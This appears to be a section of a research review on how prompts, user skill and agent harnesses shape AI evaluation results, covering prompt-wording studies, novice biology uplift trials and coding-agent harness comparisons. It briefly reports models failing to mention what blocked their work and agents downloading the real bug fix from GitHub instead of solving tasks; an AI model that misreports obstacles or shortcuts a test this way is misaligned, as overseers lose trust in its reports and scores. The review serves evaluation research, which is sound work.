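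At least three of those four changes also alter the task. In Python, a set is a different kind of object from a list, and a function that prints a number on the screen doesn't return it for the rest of the program to use. So the line between wording and content is less sharp than the paper's title implies. But the result is convincing for ordinary differences in vocabulary, because the researchers changed the words directly instead of relying on a correlation.

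A prompt can include all the necessary information and still fail because its wording is ambiguous. One student asked for code to total the masses of all the planets in a dictionary (a Python table of names and values), with an entry added only "if the key is a planet". The dictionary was called "planets", and the model wrote code that checked whether each name was in the dictionary. Every name was, so the check excluded nothing.

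### Old prompts on a new model

How much detail a prompt needs also depends on how much the model can use. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* by randomly assigning 3,750 people to use the image generator DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt first. The participants didn't know which version they had, and they wrote nearly 37,000 prompts in total.

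The study had two experiments. In one, participants tried to copy a target image, and software measured how similar their results were to it. In the other, they designed a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a Vermont brewery and required a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model compared pairs of logos, and the researchers converted its choices into a quality score.

People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks, but they had also written different prompts. To separate the two causes, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If Q(m, p) is the average quality of model m's images with prompts p, the total gain splits into two parts:

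Q(new, new prompts) − Q(old, old prompts) = [Q(new, old prompts) − Q(old, old prompts)] + [Q(new, new prompts) − Q(new, old prompts)]

The first bracket is the gain from the better model with the prompts held fixed. The second is the further gain from the prompts people wrote while using the better model.

| Task | Total gain | From the model | From changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying an image (similarity) | 0.0164 | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.0079 (48%) |
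| Designing a logo (quality score) | 0.8075 | 0.748 (93%) | 0.0577 (7%) |

Users of DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer in both experiments. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed about the same, so the extra words seem to have added description. This mattered for copying an image, because omitting a detail makes the result wrong. For a logo, the model can fill in most of the details and still produce something good.

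The estimate that half the gain came from prompts is imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the prompts' contribution, so prompts could account for less than a tenth of the total gain or nearly all of it. The total gain in copying was modest, at 0.19 standard deviations. The newer prompts made no clear difference on DALL-E 2, so their benefit depended on having a model that could follow them.

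In the copying task, having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 couldn't see the target image, so it often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that didn't fit. In the logo task, rewriting made no significant difference.

Jahani and colleagues tested one upgrade of one kind of model, which processed each prompt with no memory of earlier ones. If the result carries over to language models, an evaluator who reruns last year's prompts on this year's model will miss some of the improvement on tasks with a fixed goal.

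### Teaching novices to state requirements

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how people without AI expertise write prompts. Ten participants tried to improve a chatbot that gave instructions, using a tool that let them edit its prompt and test the results. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, four were professional programmers and three were amateurs. The participants tried ideas as they came to mind but struggled to make systematic progress. They also treated the model like a person, speaking to it politely and tending not to repeat an instruction even after hearing that repetition helped.

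Some of those habits matter less now. In the Wharton tests, politeness had little effect on average scores, and newer models may not need repeated instructions. The unsystematic approach has lasted longer, as the students' repeated rewording shows.

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues tested whether training could change what inexperienced users leave out. They call their approach requirement-oriented prompt engineering, where a requirement is a condition the output has to meet. Thirty novices saw examples of a working game or chatbot and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. The score was the average of two percentages: the share of requirements the prompt stated correctly, and the share of desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output. In pilot tests, novices averaged 28% and experts got full marks.

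The researchers randomly divided the novices into two groups of 15 for a 40-minute session. The control group watched a tutorial on standard advice, such as giving the model a persona, specifying a format and including examples, and then practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised only how to list requirements. A chatbot tutor compared each list with a reference list and hinted at what was missing or wrong. For example, a learner who had forgotten the title of a game might get a question about what was on top of the board.

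The requirements group improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the control group gained 0.7 points from 24.8%. People in the requirements group left out an average of 3.2 requirements, down from 5.6. When they could revise a prompt after seeing ChatGPT's output, 8 of the 15 people in this group changed the requirements. Five of them fully succeeded, two made partial progress and one added an incorrect requirement. In the control group, 5 people changed nothing and 8 made only superficial edits.

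Half of the score measured the skill that only one group had practised, so the 19-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit of the training. The half that measured output rose by 12.7 points, a smaller but still significant gain. The requirements group also had individual feedback and spent 19 minutes on the final test, compared with 14 for the other group. The training clearly taught people something useful, but the trial was small and tested them immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to tasks without examples to copy.

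Even after training, the novices averaged 41%, far below the experts. Stating everything that matters about even a simple game is hard, and one training session is probably not enough to learn how.

Ma and colleagues also ran everyone's prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts. It added personas, structure and smoother language. It could also add a requirement common to most versions of a game, such as a message for a tie. But 51 prompts left out an unusual requirement, crossing out the winning squares, and the tool didn't add it to any of them. With the tool, the control group's improvement rose to 7.3 points, still well below the other group's 19.1 without it.

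### What newer models infer and what they have to ask

An expert's prompt draws on knowledge of the task and skill in handling the model. Models and software have made much of that skill unnecessary. Reasoning models work through steps without being told to, GPT-4o mini correctly interpreted most of the students' odd vocabulary, and a tool can add structure to a prompt.

Task knowledge is harder to replace because only the user knows some of it. A model can guess that a bill should be rounded to the nearest cent, but not that a particular game should cross out the winning squares. On incomplete student prompts, GPT-4o scored 46% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 16%, which suggests that some models are much better than others at filling in common knowledge, although GPT-4o also did better with complete prompts.

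Relying on a model to guess unstated requirements is risky. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met such requirements by default 41.1% of the time. But results from incomplete prompts were twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Listing every requirement didn't consistently help either, because requirements can conflict and models have trouble following many at once, so expertise includes knowing which ones can safely be left out.

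A more capable model can make complete instructions more valuable. Ma and colleagues repeated their test with o3-mini, a reasoning model, whose output scored 9.7 points higher than GPT-4o's with the same prompts. The trained group's gain over the session rose from 19 to 23 points, while the control group's was only 2. The better model did more of what people asked, which helped most when they had asked for the right things.

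When a prompt leaves out a fact that only the user knows, the model has to detect the omission and ask for the fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why this is difficult. The text of an ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, so a model can detect them. But a request that lacks a fact may look complete, and the model can assume a value and answer confidently without anyone noticing.

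Recent systems still seldom ask users for missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave incomplete questions to deep research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. Every agent, including GPT-5.4 with tools, most often answered without acknowledging that anything was missing. When the agents did acknowledge a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued. GPT-5.4 stated its assumptions more often than some of the others, which gives users a chance to correct them. The paper suggests that the missing details may often have been easy enough to guess when agents didn't acknowledge them, but answer quality fell for a large proportion of the incomplete questions.

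Models do better when they have guidelines on what information to request. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) used a search program to find what information a good prompt for each kind of task should include, much as Lucchetti's teachers did by hand. When models used these guidelines to request missing information, their success rate rose by 33 points on incomplete programming problems and their accuracy by 14 points on incomplete maths problems. The paper also found that the losses from incomplete prompts could be reduced very little without information from the user. Guidelines like these could have prompted the student with the grocery bill to mention rounding, but users still have to know the answers to the model's questions.

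## Novices using language models on biology tasks

AI developers worry that a language model could help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. Few people have the necessary expertise, and a sufficiently helpful model could weaken the protection this scarcity provides. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has therefore promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same people could do with a search engine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory study found a fivefold gain for novices.

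A model's exam results don't show how much it helps novices. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, writing in 2026 for METR, a research group that tests AI models, pointed out that this didn't show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. A novice has to ask the right questions, judge the replies and carry out the work.

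### How an uplift study works

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. If these score H, A and HA, two ratios summarise the result:

- The uplift ratio, HA/H, is above 1 if people did better with the model than without it.
- The synergy ratio, HA/max(H, A), is above 1 only if people with the model beat both the unaided people and the model alone.

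The uplift ratio is easy to interpret, but it becomes unstable when few people succeed without the model. If nobody does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model may have enabled something previously impossible. An infinite ratio can also occur by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 3%, a group of 20 people will have no successes more than half the time.

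### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured all three conditions on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Ten participants from fields such as English, film and psychology answered short questions over two months. They alternated between using only the internet and using both the internet and several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer tasks, and the researchers assigned each participant to one condition. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

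Novices with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. These are some of the scores, in percent. A dash means the paper has no such score or shows it only in a chart.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
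| Molecular biology | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 (best) |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | – | 21.1 (best), 10.7 (average) |
| One programming task from ABC-Bench | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long virology task | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

The 4.16 in the paper's main result appears to be an odds ratio, although the paper says that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. The paper also describes the 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an interval for an odds ratio, and the accuracies it reports fit that description better. After a statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives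 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%, close to the reported 17%.

That is still a large gain, and on virology troubleshooting the uplift ratio was 5.4. But the short-answer results all come from the same ten people, most of them hourly staff who were not rewarded for good answers. They may not represent novices in general, and a determined attacker would have more reason to try hard.

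Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results. However, the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology questions. The comparison therefore shows only that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match an expert working quickly without one.

The long virology task was the exception to the overall gain. All human participants received the key scientific paper for it, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. That section accounted for three of the ten scoring criteria in one part of the task, so they scored participants on the other seven. The standalone models had the full instructions but not the paper, and two of the four refused most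 or all of the prompts, which were scored as zeros. The models' average on this task is therefore a poor measure of what they could do.

### Did the novices fail to get the models' best work?

Standalone models often did better than novices using models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the users did not elicit the models' best performance. On the 40 molecular biology questions, the best standalone model scored 24 points higher than the novices, and the synergy ratio was 0.51. With that many questions, the novices' score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap is hard to dismiss as chance. On LAB-Bench the gap was 18 points and the ratio was 0.70, but with 28 questions that gap is only about two standard errors.

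Part of the gap may come from which models the novices used. On these two task sets, the table compares novices with the best standalone model, but novices didn't know in advance which model that would be. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and spread the rest among many others. On the pathogen questions, where an average is available, novices with models scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%, so copying the answers of a randomly chosen model would have worked about as well.

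Participants' notes also give some direct evidence of weaker prompts. In the standalone tests of the multiple-choice questions, each model received the full question and all the answer options, and had to identify every correct one. One novice instead asked a model to explain a procedure, compared the explanation with the options and asked for facts to eliminate some of them. Another noticed that a model's answers changed depending on whether it saw the options, and that it selected the best answers instead of all the correct ones. Missing one correct option loses the whole mark on questions that require the complete set. On another task, a participant got only general suggestions until they made the request more specific.

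These are individual cases, and most users asked for direct answers at some point. Users may also have received correct answers and rejected them. According to the paper, 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify a model's output, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. No group of 57 or fewer people can produce a figure of 83.1%, so the percentages probably count some people more than once. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits the idea that participants trusted the models too little.

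Zhang and colleagues don't report how often users overrode a correct answer, so it is unknown how much of the gap arose before the model replied and how much afterwards. The records needed to find out may exist, because the study's software logged all messages except those to one research tool. Counting the correct answers in those messages, as Bean and colleagues did with conversations between patients and medical chatbots, would show how much of the gap arose at each stage.

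Participants also had good reason to check the models' answers, because a user who copied every answer from the best model on the molecular biology questions would still have been wrong half the time. But they had trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models.

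On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best standalone model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add value on open-ended questions. However, participants attempted only 18 of the questions, so the difference is about one correct answer. A few participants had also found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, so the researchers ended data collection on it early. The result is too weak to support a claim about when people improve on models.

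### How hard the evaluators tried

The standalone results are fixed-prompt scores, and the models' ceiling scores may be higher. On the short-answer tests, the models worked zero-shot, while the novices could search the web, compare several models and ask follow-up questions. If the ceiling scores are higher, novices fell even further short of what the models could do than the table suggests.

Later results on one of the task sets support this concern, although they also involve newer models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) runs models in a harness on tasks that combine biology and programming. Leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks, and one model wrote a routine laboratory protocol that a robot carried out successfully.

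The study also does not measure the difference between novice and expert prompting. It had no group of experts using models, and some of its biology novices had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models. To separate the effect of biology knowledge from that of prompting skill, researchers would also need prompts from biologists using the same models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from models than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. If so, a study limited to novices could underestimate how much models help biology students.

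Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability. That is true, but for tasks that end with an answer on a screen, the model's standalone score may be the more cautious estimate of risk. A novice can close much of the gap between their score and the model's by pasting in the whole question and accepting the reply, which takes far less practice than learning biology. Laboratory work is different because a person still has to carry out the instructions.

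### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, together represented the main stages of producing a virus, and the researchers used only low-risk materials. Participants received goals but no instructions.

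The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models, including how to write prompts. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, reports these success rates for the individual tasks:

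| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Five people with only the internet (6.6%) and four with models (5.2%) did so. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The ratio would have been 1.23 if one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without them.

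There were some signs of a benefit. The effect of the models was closest to significant on the cell-growing task, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 22 comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

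### What the null result rules out

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was better at ruling out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how much uplift would be alarming, such as a fivefold increase, and then testing whether the result is reliably below it. The upper end of the trial's interval is 2.62, so the trial provides good evidence against an average fivefold increase but can't exclude a doubling. This conclusion applies only to people like these participants, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

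The trial can't show that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, because its success rate doesn't distinguish between different causes of failure. A participant could fail because the model gave bad advice, because the prompt left out something important, because they didn't follow good advice, or because they made a mistake at the bench.

Hong and colleagues suspect that prompting was part of the problem. Forty percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a model things that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. Participants used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million each, but those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. They infer that good results may require more prompting skill than a four-hour course provides.

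That inference is plausible, but the usage figures don't support it well. People who struggle may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from using the models more. Participants also seem to have had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They had more trouble with assembling DNA, where a model had to make specific choices about materials and often got them wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

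A better-trained group might therefore have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. An evaluator who wants that estimate needs users and methods closer to those of the likely attackers.

### Bad advice and weak prompts

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported an analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. In the DNA task, the analysis looked at a planning decision that required no manual skill. The original trial had counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials because their requests included the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a workable plan in their final attempt.

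Twelve people with models went on to complete the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 whose plans could have worked. A larger share of the failures therefore came before the manual work than it appeared from the original figures. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a correct plan, because people who planned well may also have been better at the bench.

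Some of the planning mistakes came from the models themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled low-quality prompts much less well. If a model gives the right advice only when an expert asks, novices can make little use of that capability. A newer model that also gives the right advice in response to poor prompts could help novices more, even if its score with expert prompts is the same.

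This is a good reason to expect greater uplift from current models, as Rodriguez and colleagues do, but it isn't a measurement of it. People would write different prompts with a newer model, and they would still have to recognise good advice and carry it out. The public evidence on novices remains largely a year old. When *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reviewed the subject in September 2026, its main evidence was still the computer study and the laboratory trial, both of which used models from 2025.

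Large trials take months, while developers release new models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to forecast the uplift from a new model, and running another human trial when the forecast is worrying. The formula would have to be fitted to earlier trials, each of which provides only one or a few data points. It would also have to account for the users and the type of task, because models from the same few months greatly improved novices' answers at a computer but made no clear difference to how many finished the work in a laboratory.

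## Agents tested under different instructions and software

Most of the tests described so far gave a model one prompt or a short conversation and scored what it wrote. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, sometimes for hours, by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. At every step, software called a harness sends it a new prompt built from instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. An evaluator therefore has to choose a set of software, and poorly chosen software can make a capable model fail for reasons that have little to do with wording.

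### What replaces the single prompt

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three harnesses for programming: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They differ in most of the choices that take the place of a single prompt:

- *Standing instructions and tool descriptions.* The harness sends these with every step. They come to 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.
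- *Tools.* mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line. The other two add tools for searching and editing files.
- *Memory handling.* A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Claude Code and OpenCode condense the history of a run when it gets long. mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and stops when the window is full.
- *Retry rules.* When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't.

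The evaluator also limits the tokens and time an agent can use. In its own runs, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new text and 20 million of reread text. The harness shows the model how many tokens remain after every turn, and makes it submit its work as it stands once it exceeds either limit.

Standing instructions can change a model's measured behaviour as well as its measured skill. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models had done worse than their predecessor in two tests of whether a model mentions what blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Tests without those instructions will therefore show a higher rate of omissions than Codex users experience.

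### A failed repair, step by step

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from twelve Python projects. The agent receives the code and a report and has to fix the bug, and tests then check the fix. The run below is invented, but researchers have documented the kinds of failure it shows. In this run, a library prints negative durations without the minus sign, and the model has a context window of 20,480 tokens.

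1. *Search.* The model looks for the relevant code and the tool returns 683 lines, as one did in a run that Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, traced. At about four characters per token, its 26,684 characters fill a third of the window. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe a tool that shows only 100 lines at a time, which would have left more room.
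2. *Repetition.* Several turns later, the model repeats the same search without having changed any code. In Lewis's run, the harness detected this and told the model to change its approach. Here, nothing stops it.
3. *Editing.* The model calls the editing tool in the wrong format and wastes more turns on error messages. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call the tools provided. Epoch AI now offers editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles, which other developers often adopt.
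4. *Renaming.* The model corrects the calculation but also renames the function. The tests call the old name, so they fail. Epoch AI's prompt tells models not to modify the tests, partly to discourage changes like this.
5. *The end of the run.* The model notices the problem and starts to restore the old name, but the history has filled the window and the harness ends the run. Shortening the old search results would have given it time to finish.

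The script records a 0, although the model had found the bug and corrected the calculation. The instruction at step 4 alone could have made the run pass. A few more turns could also have been enough, and either a better tool at step 1 or better memory handling at step 5 would have provided them.

### Different scores for the same model

Brand and Denain of Epoch AI measured DeepSeek R1-0528 at 33% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published score was 62.3% without a custom harness and 70.2% with one. In later work, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It concluded that the harness affected scores more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark.

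Even scores from the same evaluator may not be comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. Scores can also depend on the programming interface used to connect to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers.

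Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the best that models can do. The first corresponds to the fixed-prompt score and the second to the ceiling score. But a model doesn't always perform better in a commercial product than in a plain harness.

### When a more elaborate harness adds nothing

METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with the developers' products by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop of actions and results. The other, Triframe, has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

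METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, in case the first limit was too low, but this barely changed the result.

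The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended its runs by offering to do more, although no user was present. METR tested these products largely as they come, and it thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve their results.

Two later studies also found no general advantage for a developer's own harness. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used 80 private tasks that the models can't have seen in training, and Liu and Han used 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

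| Study | Model | Developer's harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% and 93.4% |

Arjmandi's study was small, and its 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points in favour of the other harness to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's. Liu and Han's study is more informative because they ran seven models in all three harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%.

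Without those repeated runs, chance variation could have been mistaken for an effect of the harness. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of 445 tasks, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference if that run is taken alone. In another run of the same comparison, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other.

Some differences between harnesses were real, but they depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set. In 34 of its OpenCode runs, a reply reached the length limit and the harness didn't prompt the model to continue. All but one of those runs failed. Liu and Han reran 73 affected tasks twice each with a higher limit. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with the length limit causing some failures but could still be chance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash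 scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

A harness can also score badly because of a poor connection to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A gap that large is a reason to read the failed runs before attributing a low score to the model.

Rewriting the harness automatically doesn't reliably help either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with repeated attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness and 67.4% after several rounds of rewriting. Making five attempts with the original harness and letting the model pick the best raised the average to 72.3%. With so few tasks, the ranking of these methods is uncertain, but there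 is no sign that rewriting helped.

### Running out of memory, tokens or time

Lewis found a much larger effect by changing how a single harness used limited memory. The control version kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The improved version shortened old tool results, interrupted repetition and prevented some common command errors. Both ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

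| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, the improved version solved 29 more tasks than the control. That is about half of the 59 tasks the control lost when its window shrank from the largest size to the smallest. The fraction is approximate because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times. The improved version also took about twice as many turns, mainly because it could keep working after the control had stopped. Its advantage disappeared when the model had plenty of room, which helps explain why harnesses made so little difference in other studies, where most runs didn't reach a limit.

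Token budgets can favour one harness in the same way. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight budget, the harness that uses more tokens would run out first and its score would fall. Using more tokens doesn't necessarily improve results, though. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

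The scoring of runs that reach a time limit also affects the pass rate. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and tested whatever code the agent had written by then. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 already contained a working solution. The original plan was to count all 81 as failures, which would have lowered the overall pass rate by nearly 3 points. That rule would suit a test of whether an agent can finish by itself, but it would understate how often the model can fix the code.

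The computer that runs an agent can also limit its performance. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different settings for computing resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the model's success rate rose.

### From 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

NVIDIA announced in August 2026 that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. The benchmark consists of games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring rule that rewards efficiency by dividing the human baseline's number of actions on a completed level by the agent's, then squaring the result. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would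 therefore score 25%, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a model can solve only 30% of the games.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the official score as 30.16%. The foundation tests models without a harness, using a five-sentence prompt that tells the model it is playing a game and should win. The model gets no tools, and only its latest reply carries over to the next turn.

AVO gave Opus 5 a lasting memory, a supervisor that redirected it when it got stuck, and each screen as an exact grid of text. NVIDIA says the agent received no description of the rules or goals, which would mean the harness didn't contain the solutions. But NVIDIA based parts of the game interface on VISTA, an earlier harness that had completed the same games, so the design drew on some knowledge of what works on ARC-AGI-3.

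The two scores also come from different games. NVIDIA used the 25 public games, while the foundation bases its official scores on private games that are harder and deliberately different. The reasoning settings differed too, and NVIDIA warns against treating the 70-point difference as AVO's contribution. Measuring AVO's contribution would require running Opus 5 with and without it on the same unseen games.

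Other developers have since reported similar scores. Strands Agents reached 99.95% with Opus 5 and published its harness, so outsiders can check it for built-in knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the model named in its title. Strands Agents says that model also used a custom harness.

### Eliciting a capability or supplying it

The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves, to show how little a perfect public score can mean. The harness scores 100% on every public game and would do so with any model, because it supplies the whole solution. Its score is therefore not evidence of what the model can do.

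By contrast, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) gave a Codex agent files, a command line and Python. The program that started and restarted the games contained no game-solving logic. These tools are general-purpose, so an agent that wins with them has worked out the game for itself.

Many harnesses fall between these extremes. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify how a harness should present the screen. The harness could send an image, a grid of symbols or a summary of the objects. A summary leaves the model less to perceive, which would matter more in a test of perception than in a test of planning.

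A general tool can also supply a solution by accident. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Web access, though reasonable for a programmer, had let agents find the fix instead of repairing the code themselves. An evaluator has to check what information the tools can reach, as well as whether they have other uses.

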